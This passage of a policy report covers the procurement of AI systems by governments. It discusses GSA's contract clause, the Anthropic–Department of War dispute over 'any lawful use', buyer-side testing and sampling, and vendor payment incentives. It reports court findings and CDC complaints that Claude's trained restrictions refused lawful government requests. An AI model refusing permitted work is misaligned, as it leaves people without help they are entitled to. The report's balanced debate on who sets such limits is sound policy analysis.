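The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other federal agencies buy through, went further in a draft clause published in March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing to answer or carry out an analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

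The draft also stated that this ban did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor could comply fully where refusals came from its usage policy, a filter or a system prompt. But if a model still declined a lawful request because of its training, after the vendor had changed everything else, the draft does not make clear whether the vendor would have broken the ban or whether the statement about retraining would excuse it.

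Its rules would have given the government ownership of any customised version made for it and barred the vendor from using that version for anyone else. But the vendor would have kept its rights in the base model, so it would have had a reason to make improvements there instead of in a version it had to give up.

The draft repeated the two principles from the executive order but left out the exception for judgments that users can readily discover. It required vendors to make only "commercial efforts" to comply. The government could test the deployed system with its own benchmarks at any time and keep them secret. Secrecy prevents vendors from training their models on the test questions, but it also prevents them from knowing what counts as bias. A vendor may therefore make its model avoid whatever it thinks current officials dislike, and it would have to guess again when a new administration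 changed the test.

In June, GSA issued a second draft that narrowed the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and required written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles".

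GSA issued the clause in late September, and it took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes.

| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to be truthful | "Reasonable efforts" to be factual, accurate and objective |
| Partisan judgments | Vendor must not intentionally build them in | Ban removed |
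| Government tests for bias | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | All reasonable costs | At most 25% of the affected order |

Under a "reasonable efforts" standard, compliance depends on what the vendor did, so a wrong answer from the model would not by itself be a breach. The right to suspend is much stronger because the government can use it without proving anything. Since the tests can still cover bias and "unsolicited ideological content", vendors have a reason to care about neutrality even without the ban on partisan judgments.

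The March draft's ban on refusals was part of the licence that GSA later narrowed. Will does not list such a ban among the final terms, but this doesn't prove that GSA dropped it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service. How much that rule matters depends on whether anything in the final text conflicts with a vendor's right to refuse.

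GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that many agencies use. It issued the clause as a deviation from its existing rules, so the clause could be used immediately. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment will follow. M-26-04 still requires contracts to address both principles, so an agency that uses the GSA clause may have to add its own neutrality term.

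### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had no objection to Claude's usage policy when it agreed in July 2025 to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

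On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. Such a term concerns what the buyer may do, so it changes the usage policy but doesn't require any change to the model. However, a vendor that accepts the term may come under pressure to remove trained refusals that block lawful uses.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite" at a meeting on February 24. He then gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and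 Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The department based its supply-chain label on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked the ban |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the label during the case |
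| August 27 | Northern District of California | Found for Anthropic on almost all claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the label, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it no longer relied on a claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems. Its conduct also seemed inconsistent with a fear of sabotage, because Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before applying the label, and the department was still negotiating a contract with it immediately afterwards.

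In April, the D.C. Circuit had traced the label more narrowly to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses by contract, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The September majority found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

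That last finding seems to conflict with the California court's view that the military usage policy was purely contractual, but the two courts may have had different versions of Claude in mind. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Because that model was designed for the general public, its refusals are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a military operation.

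The September ruling leaves in place a label that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Much less is public about other vendors' terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had "never raised" such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He was bargaining at the time, and his remark does not show what those vendors signed or whether their models would refuse any lawful military task.

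### Who should set the limits

The department has a strong democratic argument. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but they have little control over a software supplier's policies. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use is in effect making public policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The D.C. Circuit majority likewise held that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

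Relying on a product whose maker may object also creates practical uncertainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave this uncertainty too little weight. (AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank that supports the department's position.) The CDC episode shows that the problem also arises in civilian work, where a public-health agency may need answers about dangerous diseases that a vendor has good reason to withhold from the public.

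Suppliers know things about their models that buyers do not. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. A maker's warning that its product is unfit for some use deserves attention even when the use is legal. He made a different argument about surveillance, writing that AI makes new kinds of it possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He may well be right, but that is a reason for Congress to change the law, and it is less clear why a supplier should fill the gap in the meantime.

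Both sides accept that Anthropic could decline the work and that the department could buy elsewhere. Lin wrote in March that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Her injunction (Lin, 2026) left the department free to switch providers. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the government may also penalise a supplier that refuses work and bar its contractors from using that supplier's products.

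Such penalties affect what other suppliers will agree to. The trade association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If every vendor concludes that keeping a restriction could shut it out of the whole defence market, the department will learn little about which uses are safe from vendors' silence.

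It also matters whether a supplier sets limits in the contract or in the model's training. A buyer can read a contractual restriction before signing and plan around it or choose a competitor, whereas a refusal learned in training may first appear during urgent work. This makes contractual limits easier to defend, though they can also be unclear. According to the D.C. Circuit, the parties disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation that was already under way. Amodei had said that Anthropic never objected to particular operations.

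Another objection to terms that dictate a model's answers is that they may affect the vendor's other customers. Under the executive order, the government should be wary of regulating how models sold to private customers work, and the March draft said retraining was unnecessary. But Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump encouraged "all American companies to join us" when he signed the order. M-26-04 treats the effect of other governments' requirements on models sold to federal agencies as a concern too, since it lets agencies ask what a vendor changed to satisfy a foreign or state government.

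### Whether any model has changed

There is no documented case of a vendor retraining a model because of the order, the memo, the GSA clause or the "any lawful use" term. The clearest effect so far is on a usage policy. Anthropic offered to drop most of its restrictions after the department asked it to allow all lawful uses.

Claude Gov shows that a large buyer can get a separate version with looser safeguards, but it is weaker evidence that contract terms shape a model's behavior. The department was using it four months before the executive order and well before anyone proposed "any lawful use". Anthropic also worked with the CDC and outside partners to resolve refusals at the agency, but it was responding to a customer's complaint. The California ruling does not specify whether Anthropic changed the model, its filters or only the agency's access.

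Little is public about the two principles beyond their text. M-26-04 has required contract terms on them since December 2025, but it does not require agencies to publish what vendors disclose. Under the GSA clause, a vendor must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. Those notices could eventually provide a dated record of how models changed, if agencies release them.

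Researchers could look for an effect without waiting for the notices by running the same prompts through a vendor's commercial and government versions before and after it signs a contract. Better factual accuracy in both versions would be weak evidence of an effect, because private customers want accurate answers too. If only the government version changed its answers to questions about race or gender, that would be much stronger evidence. If both versions changed those answers, the vendor might have changed its common model to satisfy the government, or it might have been following public opinion.

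## What the buyer can inspect, test and refuse

A buyer doesn't need to see inside a model to find out whether it works. If the contract allows it, the buyer can run the model on cases with known answers, recheck a sample of its decisions and refuse changes that make it worse. The lack of such checks harmed tens of thousands of people in Michigan.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Fast Enterprises built the main system, and SAS supplied separate fraud-detection software. MiDAS compared what claimants reported with employers' records. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If no reply came in time, or the answers matched a preset pattern, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud with no employee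 involved. Some mismatches occurred because MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, including weeks without work.

The state demanded penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits and took money from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
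| Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, says 34,000 people were wrongly accused, which matches the number of automated findings in the table. It also gives the widely quoted figure that 93 percent of findings were false, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated cases. At most 15 percent of the automated findings were therefore correct.

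Claimants sued the state, and some also sued the vendors in federal court. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the MiDAS contract had no terms on audits or testing. Such terms could have exposed the problem before launch. But Michigan could have reviewed its own fraud findings without the vendor's permission. Because 85 percent of them were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have had a more than 99.9 percent chance of containing mostly wrong ones.

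### A test on data the vendor has not seen

Before accepting a system, the buyer can run it on past cases that the vendor has never had. This identifies a model that does well on the vendor's data and badly on the buyer's. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a model that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought to assess disaster damage from aerial images. The model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and officials expected more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images.

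The test needs to include enough wrong payments. Suppose a contract requires the system to catch 90 percent of them (its recall), but it really catches 85 percent. With 100 wrong payments in the test, the system has about a one in ten chance of passing by luck. With 400, the chance falls below one in 200. If a tenth of payments are wrong, the buyer needs about 4,000 randomly chosen payments to get 400 wrong ones. Staff should also recheck some of the old decisions used to score the test, because a model can score well by repeating past caseworkers' mistakes.

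How much a test protects the buyer depends on who runs it and who sets the standard. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the vendor to test the system before delivery, against metrics and pass marks set beforehand. The buyer can insist on a test in its own environment, but the vendor still performs it. In a contract template from the City and County of San Francisco (2026), acceptance means that the software meets the specifications in its documentation. If the vendor wrote the documentation, it has largely set the standard for its own software, although the template also provides for a test plan with performance standards.

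Testing is useful only if the buyer is willing to reject the product. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Officials running Maven, a military program that finds possible targets in images, gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones, which makes it cheaper to reject a product.

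### Logs of scores and thresholds

Once the system is running, the buyer needs a record for each case of the model version, the score, the threshold in force, whether the system flagged it and what staff decided. The buyer can use these records to detect whether the vendor has retuned the system without saying so.

Suppose the benefits agency's model used to flag 150 cases in every 1,000 and now flags 300. If the log shows similar scores and a lower threshold, somebody changed the setting. If the threshold is the same and the scores have risen, either the claims or the model changed, and the version number helps to show which. An agency that keeps only the flags can't tell these causes apart. An agency that also keeps the scores can work out how many cases any other threshold would have flagged.

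The European clauses require the system to log events automatically throughout its life. The vendor keeps the logs it controls and hands them over when the contract ends. Real-time access is optional, and a buyer that leaves it out would have to rely on a general right to request proof of compliance. The clauses describe the events to log only in broad terms, for example as events that help identify risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a buyer that wants scores and thresholds logged should name them.

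### Samples of flagged and unflagged cases

Staff normally investigate only the cases the system flags, which shows its precision but not its recall. To estimate recall, the buyer must also check cases the system did not flag.

A more realistic size for the benefits agency is 100,000 cases a year. Its model flags 15,000, of which 7,000 contain a wrong payment. The 85,000 unflagged cases would normally go unchecked, so the agency investigates a random 400 of them to estimate what the model missed.

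| Wrong payments found in 400 unflagged cases | Estimated total missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 425 | 94% |
| 14 | 2,975 | 70% |
| 40 | 8,500 | 45% |

The flagged cases are identical in all three rows, so however thoroughly the agency reviewed them, it could not tell whether its model catches nearly everything or less than half.

For a share *p* estimated from *n* random cases, the 95 percent margin of error is about

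1.96 × √(*p* · (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 400 cases, the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points, which it reaches when the proportion *p* is one half. The size of the caseload hardly matters, so 400 cases work about as well for a large state as for a small one. The margin is wider for any subgroup. If the sample contains 100 people from each of four regions, each region's figure could be off by 10 points.

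A small error in the estimate from the unflagged sample has a large effect on estimated recall, because the agency scales it up to 85,000 cases. Finding 14 wrong payments in 400 gives a share of 3.5 percent, plus or minus 1.8 points, so recall could be from 61 to 83 percent. A sample of 1,600 with the same share of wrong payments would narrow the range to 65 to 76 percent.

If a sample of 300 cases contains no errors, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 percent, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. That could still mean up to 850 missed cases. For rarer errors, the agency should draw more of the sample from cases that scored just under the threshold and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

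The staff who recheck the cases should not know which ones the system flagged, or they may look harder at those. States already investigate random samples of SNAP cases to calculate their payment error rates, as HMRC did for tax credits. A state could run its model on those cases to estimate recall at little extra cost.

### Notice and retesting when the model changes

An acceptance test covers only the version tested. A later update can invalidate the result, and the buyer may not know the system was updated. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) recommends that agencies require notice of every system change, a new validation after updates, and a right to refuse an update that alters the risk.

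Existing terms are weaker. In its acquisition memo M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget only encourages federal agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old one if the new one falls short. Agencies should also "consider" requiring notice of new AI features. Under the European clauses, the vendor must reassess the system after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Lowering the system's threshold for flagging people might not qualify, even if it doubled the number flagged.

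The District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook* includes a contract addendum that gives the vendor 30 days to update its fact sheet after a substantive change. In 30 days, the benefits agency's model would flag about 1,200 people. The handbook also includes a sample fact sheet from a fictitious company, under which a customer that doesn't want the updated model "cannot continue to use the system". Johnson and colleagues found that real vendors have taken a similar position with cities. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but it is harder for a city to drop software it depends on.

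Retesting takes less work than the original test because the buyer can run the old and new versions on the same cases and investigate only those where they disagree. Suppose the versions differ on 60 of 1,000 cases, and staff find the new one is right on 38 and the old one on 22. If the versions were equally good, a gap that large would arise about one time in twenty, so the agency has decent evidence of an improvement after investigating only 60 cases.

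### Control of the threshold

False positives and false negatives harm the buyer or the public, so the buyer should set the threshold. This guards against the vendor tuning the system to increase its own payment. None of the terms compared here expressly gives the buyer that power, but some call for the vendor to disclose its choices. The European clauses require technical documents to explain what the system "is designed to optimise for" and the trade-offs its designers made. The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a questionnaire for vendors, asks for every configuration option and default setting.

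A threshold of 0.2 makes sense only if about one in five cases scoring 0.2 contains an error. Weighted training can inflate the scores, so the agency can use the random samples to check them. Among cases that score between 0.3 and 0.4, roughly a third should contain an error. The agency should repeat this check after every update, since the same threshold can flag many more people when a new model produces higher scores.

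Giving the buyer control won't protect claimants from a buyer that wants too many flags. HMRC pressed Concentrix to find more errors, and an agency facing a federal penalty could lower the threshold itself. The log should therefore record the buyer's changes as well as the vendor's.

### Leaving with the data

The buyer has to be able to leave a vendor that will not fix a problem. Otherwise, its other rights only let it complain. To leave, it needs its case files, the labels that staff added and the logs, in a form that a competing vendor can use.

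Under the European clauses, the buyer owns the data it supplied or that was collected on its behalf, including cleaned and labelled versions, and the vendor must hand these over on request in a common file format. The vendor must also hand over its own datasets unless the contract makes an exception. M-25-22 requires federal contracts to include protections against lock-in, such as rights to code and models produced under the contract. The D.C. addendum is less helpful because it only requires the vendor to "delete or return" the District's data at the end. A vendor could apparently comply by deleting the data, leaving none for the next vendor to use.

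Data rights matter during a contract as well as when it ends. FEMA could not share its damage assessments with state partners because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract.

The D.C. addendum gives the buyer a stronger right to stop a system quickly. The vendor must suspend the system immediately if the contracting officer asks. If the District finds that the vendor has not promptly dealt with an incident, the vendor has ten days to fix the system or show that it is unsuitable. A benefits agency can use the right to suspend the same day if it has kept its old procedure running. Otherwise, switching off the system may stop payments.

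### Which terms bind anyone

M-25-22 binds federal agencies, which apply its requirements to vendors through contracts. It covers solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and contracts renewed after that date. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

The European clauses are a non-binding working document and do not represent the Commission's official position, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. They bind a vendor only when a buyer puts them in a contract. The EU's AI Act applies separately. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that its commentary does little to help buyers apply the clauses.

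The GovAI Coalition (2025), which the city of San José founded in 2023, reports that it had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025. Its voluntary templates, which it invites agencies to edit, include a vendor agreement that works as a legal addendum. The D.C. addendum has much the same headings and shows how such terms look in a contract. It overrides the vendor's licence terms, and any failure to comply with it is a material breach.

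| Right | M-25-22 | EU high-risk clauses | D.C. addendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on unseen data | Required for agencies' own evaluations | Vendor tests before delivery | Vendor supplies means to monitor accuracy |
| Logs | Not specified | Required, real-time access optional | Not specified |
| Sample of unflagged cases | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Changes | Notice and retesting encouraged | Vendor reassesses after substantial changes | Fact sheet updated within 30 days |
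| Buyer sets threshold | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Exit | Lock-in protections required | Data and logs handed over | Data returned or deleted |

The missing sample of unflagged cases undermines some of the other terms. The D.C. addendum, for example, lists the false negative rate among the measures a vendor might report, but nobody can calculate that rate for a working system without checking cases it did not flag.

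### Purchases that skip the checks

GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies, a sample that doesn't represent the whole government. All 44 of the contracts and agreements GAO analyzed predate the M-25-22 memo, so the study is better evidence of the problems agencies had than of how well the memo works.

FEMA used an existing contract to buy a tool that drafts disaster plans, because a new contract would have taken too long. As a result, it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The General Services Administration acquired a chatbot it had not requested when the vendor of its building-maintenance software offered one as an extra. Maven's early contracts lacked clear requirements, and officials found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. The officials later added performance requirements for the model.

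In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, employees often acquired cheap and free tools without an RFP or the IT department's knowledge. These tools can still be risky. One employee used a free transcription tool that recorded people without proper consent and could have exposed residents' information. Some cities responded with a separate AI review that applies even to free products. This review works best where every purchase goes through a single online system, because reviewers can then see what their colleagues are buying.

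Reviewers also need the authority to block a purchase. When a vendor told Rebecca, an official in one city, that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary", she refused to buy the product. Her city required AI reviews and did not accept that answer. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards.

Officials at all five federal agencies that GAO interviewed said they lacked access to experts. Staff buying a system to help decide veterans' claims struggled to write effective criteria for comparing bids. GAO examined purchases at four agencies and found that none systematically recorded what it had learned, so each team was likely to repeat the others' mistakes. Outside experts or a shared testing service could help, but some checks need little statistical skill. A caseworker who knows the benefit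 rules can judge whether a randomly chosen decision was right, and may do it better than a data scientist.

Some cities have evaluated systems themselves. One bought a gunshot detection system whose vendor supplied neither performance results nor advice on how to measure them, so staff developed their own metrics. Other cities thought evaluation was the vendor's job. Vendors should test their products, but they have little reason to publicise bad results.

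### Trade secrets and subcontractors

Even vendors that agree to answer a buyer's questions may reveal little. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed GovAI FactSheets and found that 21 gave no performance results. Of those, 18 mentioned a metric without giving a number. No vendor reported results on a public dataset. The D.C. addendum makes the vendor attest that its fact sheet is accurate, but a vendor risks little by attesting to a sheet without performance figures.

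Some of this caution is reasonable. The Coalition publishes many of the sheets, and vendors worry that competitors will get the rest through public records requests. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor told the researchers, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Disclosure went better where trust already existed. One agency got imperfect but honest answers from a vendor that did not expect them to be used against it.

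Secrecy is a much weaker reason to refuse a test than to refuse access to the code, because an agency can run its own cases through the system and record the scores without seeing any code, training data or model weights. If the agency needs the system's internals checked, an independent auditor can examine them in confidence. The European clauses allow an audit once a year and after any substantial modification, and the buyer may publish the conclusions. M-25-22 only prohibits contract terms that stop agencies from sharing test methods and results internally, so the public could pay for a test and never learn the results.

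Many vendors also build on another company's model and know little about it. Vendors using a model like GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not describe its training data because they lacked access to that information. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025) let the state request training data and measures of its quality, which such a vendor may be unable to supply. The D.C. addendum extends the District's audit rights to subcontractors, but a small vendor has little power to make a large AI company accept an audit.

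The buyer can get around much of this by testing the complete system, because a fault in the underlying model will show up in the results whoever built it. The contract should also require the vendor to name the exact model version it uses, and require notice and retesting whenever that version changes. If the AI company retires the old version, the buyer may have to accept the new one, but it will at least know when to test again.

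A buyer that asks for every possible right may drive vendors away. Before the General Services Administration finalised its AI clause, contractors warned in CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that it could have "a chilling effect". Contractors benefit from lighter terms, but the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, written for buyers, also cautions that unrealistic demands can make negotiations fail. A buyer with limited bargaining power should probably give up access to source code before it gives up testing, logs or its own data.

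### When human review works

Many agencies rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. In the original example of 1,000 cases, the benefits agency's model flags 150, of which 80 are wrong. Reviewers who overturn nine in ten of the wrong flags, and none of the correct ones, raise precision from 47 to 90 percent. If they mostly follow the system and overturn only two in ten of the wrong flags, precision rises to 52 percent. They can't improve recall either way, because they never see the cases the system didn't flag.

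People often follow an automated system's recommendation even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

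At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault produced incorrect risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, which may have alerted them to the errors, whereas a reviewer who sees only a score has nothing to compare it with.

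Michigan's own review supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Fraud findings with some staff involvement were wrong 44 percent of the time, which is still a terrible error rate for such accusations. That was about half the rate for fully automated findings, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

The European clauses require a system that helps reviewers stay aware of automation bias and lets them disregard or reverse its output. The D.C. addendum likewise gives the human's decision precedence. Even with these protections, a reviewer with 200 flags to clear in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each case.

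A contract can keep human review from becoming a formality by limiting the number of cases per reviewer and requiring the system to show the evidence behind each flag. For at least a sample of cases, reviewers should record their own decision before they see the system's. Disagreeing with the system should take no more paperwork than agreeing with it.

The buyer can also test the reviewers by mixing cases known to be wrongly flagged into their normal work. If the reviewers overturn 30 of 100 such flags, the review catches roughly 20 to 40 percent of the system's false positives. The buyer should also include some correct flags, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

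## Payment designs that make accuracy pay

Even when testing and sampling reveal wrong flags, a vendor that earns money from every flag still has a reason to produce wrong ones. The buyer can remove that reason by changing the payment terms, but most terms that discourage wrong flags also weaken the reward for finding real cases.

### What one more wrong flag is worth

Suppose the benefits agency's vendor spends $10 to process each flag, and reviewers reverse 30 percent of the wrong ones. Under a commission, the vendor earns $100 for each flag but loses the fee if reviewers reverse it. Under an accuracy bonus, the vendor earns $100,000 multiplied by the share of its flags that an audit finds correct. In that example, it has flagged 1,000 cases, 900 of them correctly. In the last design below, the agency pays $100 for each wrong payment the system prevents, measured against a control group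 of cases handled without the system. The agency counts a wrongly stopped benefit as a wrong payment.

| Payment design | One more correct flag | One more wrong flag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | −$10 | −$10 | Vendor saves money by doing less |
| Fixed fee with service credits | −$10, unless it averts a credit | −$10, unless it averts a credit | Effort stops at the target |
| Commission with clawback | +$90 | +$60 | Wrong flags are profitable |
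| Commission with clawback and $1,400 penalty | +$90 | −$360 | Works only if somebody catches mistakes |
| Bonus for audited accuracy | $0 | −$100 | Vendor flags only the surest cases |
| Payment against a control group | +$90 | −$110 | Results are slow and noisy |

A fixed fee gives the vendor no reason to flag anybody wrongly, but also no reason to find anything. This matters less for software than for a team of investigators, because scoring another case costs almost nothing once the model exists. The vendor saves mainly by neglecting maintenance, such as retraining the model when claims change. A fixed fee therefore suits a finished model that the agency tests and runs itself. Service credits, which refund part of the fee for poor performance, give the vendor a reason to meet the performance target but not to exceed it. If the credits apply only to missed cases, as in New York's ShotSpotter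 contract, a wrong flag can even help the vendor avoid a refund.

The penalty in the fourth design has to be large because most mistakes go uncaught. By the threshold condition derived for the tax-credit contract, a $1,400 penalty makes this vendor flag a case only when the flag is at least 80 percent likely to be right. If the agency raises the chance of catching a wrong flag from 0.3 to 0.6, a $650 penalty has the same effect, because a wrong flag still costs the vendor an average of $450 in lost fees and penalties.

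If appeals catch 30 percent of wrong flags, doubling that share would require the agency to recheck about 43 percent of the flags that nobody appealed. It can avoid this by charging the vendor for the estimated number of wrong flags instead of the number it finds. If a random sample of 400 flags out of 20,000 contains 40 wrong ones, the agency can charge for 2,000. A penalty of $350 per wrong flag is then enough, because the charge is meant to cover every wrong flag. But the estimate could be off by nearly 600 in either direction, so the vendor will probably contest it.

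CMS has been moving this way in its audits of Medicare Advantage, the private plans it pays more for sicker members. *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that CMS recovered only $13.7 million from audits of 37 plan contracts for 2007. It charged only for errors among the 7,437 members it sampled. For 2018 onwards, CMS intends to apply the sample's error rate to a larger group of members, but by fiscal 2024 it had recovered nothing from its more recent audits.

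Under a bonus for audited accuracy, a wrong flag costs the vendor money, but one more correct flag barely raises its accuracy rate. If the vendor cut its 1,000 flags to the 100 it was surest of and got 99 of them right, it would earn $18,000 more after costs but miss about 800 wrong payments it used to find. To prevent this, the agency would also have to reward recall, the share of all wrong payments that the system finds.

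Paying the vendor based on results against a control group rewards correct flags and penalizes wrong ones, at least if the agency counts every kind of error. But a worthless system can appear to work by chance. If 10 percent of payments are wrong without the system and each group has 1,000 cases, a worthless system has a 23 percent chance of appearing to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point. With 14,000 cases in each group, the chance falls below one in 300, but staff must investigate all 28,000 cases to measure the error rates.

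The system must also not affect the control group. In September 2012, CMS began requiring prior authorization for powered wheelchairs in seven states. CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2016* reports that by April 2016 monthly spending had fallen 78 percent in those states, from $12 million to $2.7 million, and 71 percent in states that never had the requirement, from $10 million to $2.9 million. CMS believes that national suppliers responded by changing their billing everywhere. If CMS is right, a contract that paid for the difference between the two groups of states would have missed most of the requirement's effect. But a contract that paid for the whole drop in the seven states would have paid mostly for savings the requirement didn't produce if something else caused the national fall.

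### How Medicare changed its auditors' commission

Since 2005, CMS has paid private companies, known as recovery audit contractors, a share of the improper payments they find in claims Medicare has already paid. The auditors search claims data for likely errors, and clinicians or billing specialists then review medical records. The program began as a trial in six states, and Congress later extended it nationwide. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program* explains that Medicare's regular claims processors work for a fixed annual budget, but Congress required contingency fees for the auditors. CMS could therefore change the terms of those fees but not replace them with a flat fee.

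During the trial, auditors kept their fees even if they later lost an appeal. Doctors and hospitals complained that this encouraged aggressive findings, according to GAO's *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting*. Under the national programme, an auditor must refund its fee if it loses at any level of appeal. For most claims, the fees in fiscal 2016 ranged from 10.4 to 14.4 percent.

Complaints continued despite the clawback. In fiscal 2013, auditors corrected $3.75 billion, and providers appealed 30.7 percent of the claims that auditors found were overpaid, according to Snell's *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*. Hospitals cited their own surveys, in which 70 percent of appeals succeeded, but CMS counted only 18.1 percent of appealed claims as overturned. The health department's inspector general thought the auditors were more accurate than their critics claimed, according to California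 Healthline's *OIG*.

CMS then tightened the terms, which CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017) lists with their dates.

| In force from | New term | If the auditor falls short |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | At least 95% accuracy | CMS lets it request fewer medical records |
| May 2015 | Under 10% overturned at the first appeal, with some exclusions | Corrective plan, which can include fewer requests or a halt to some reviews |
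| October 2016 | No fee until the second level of appeal is over | – |

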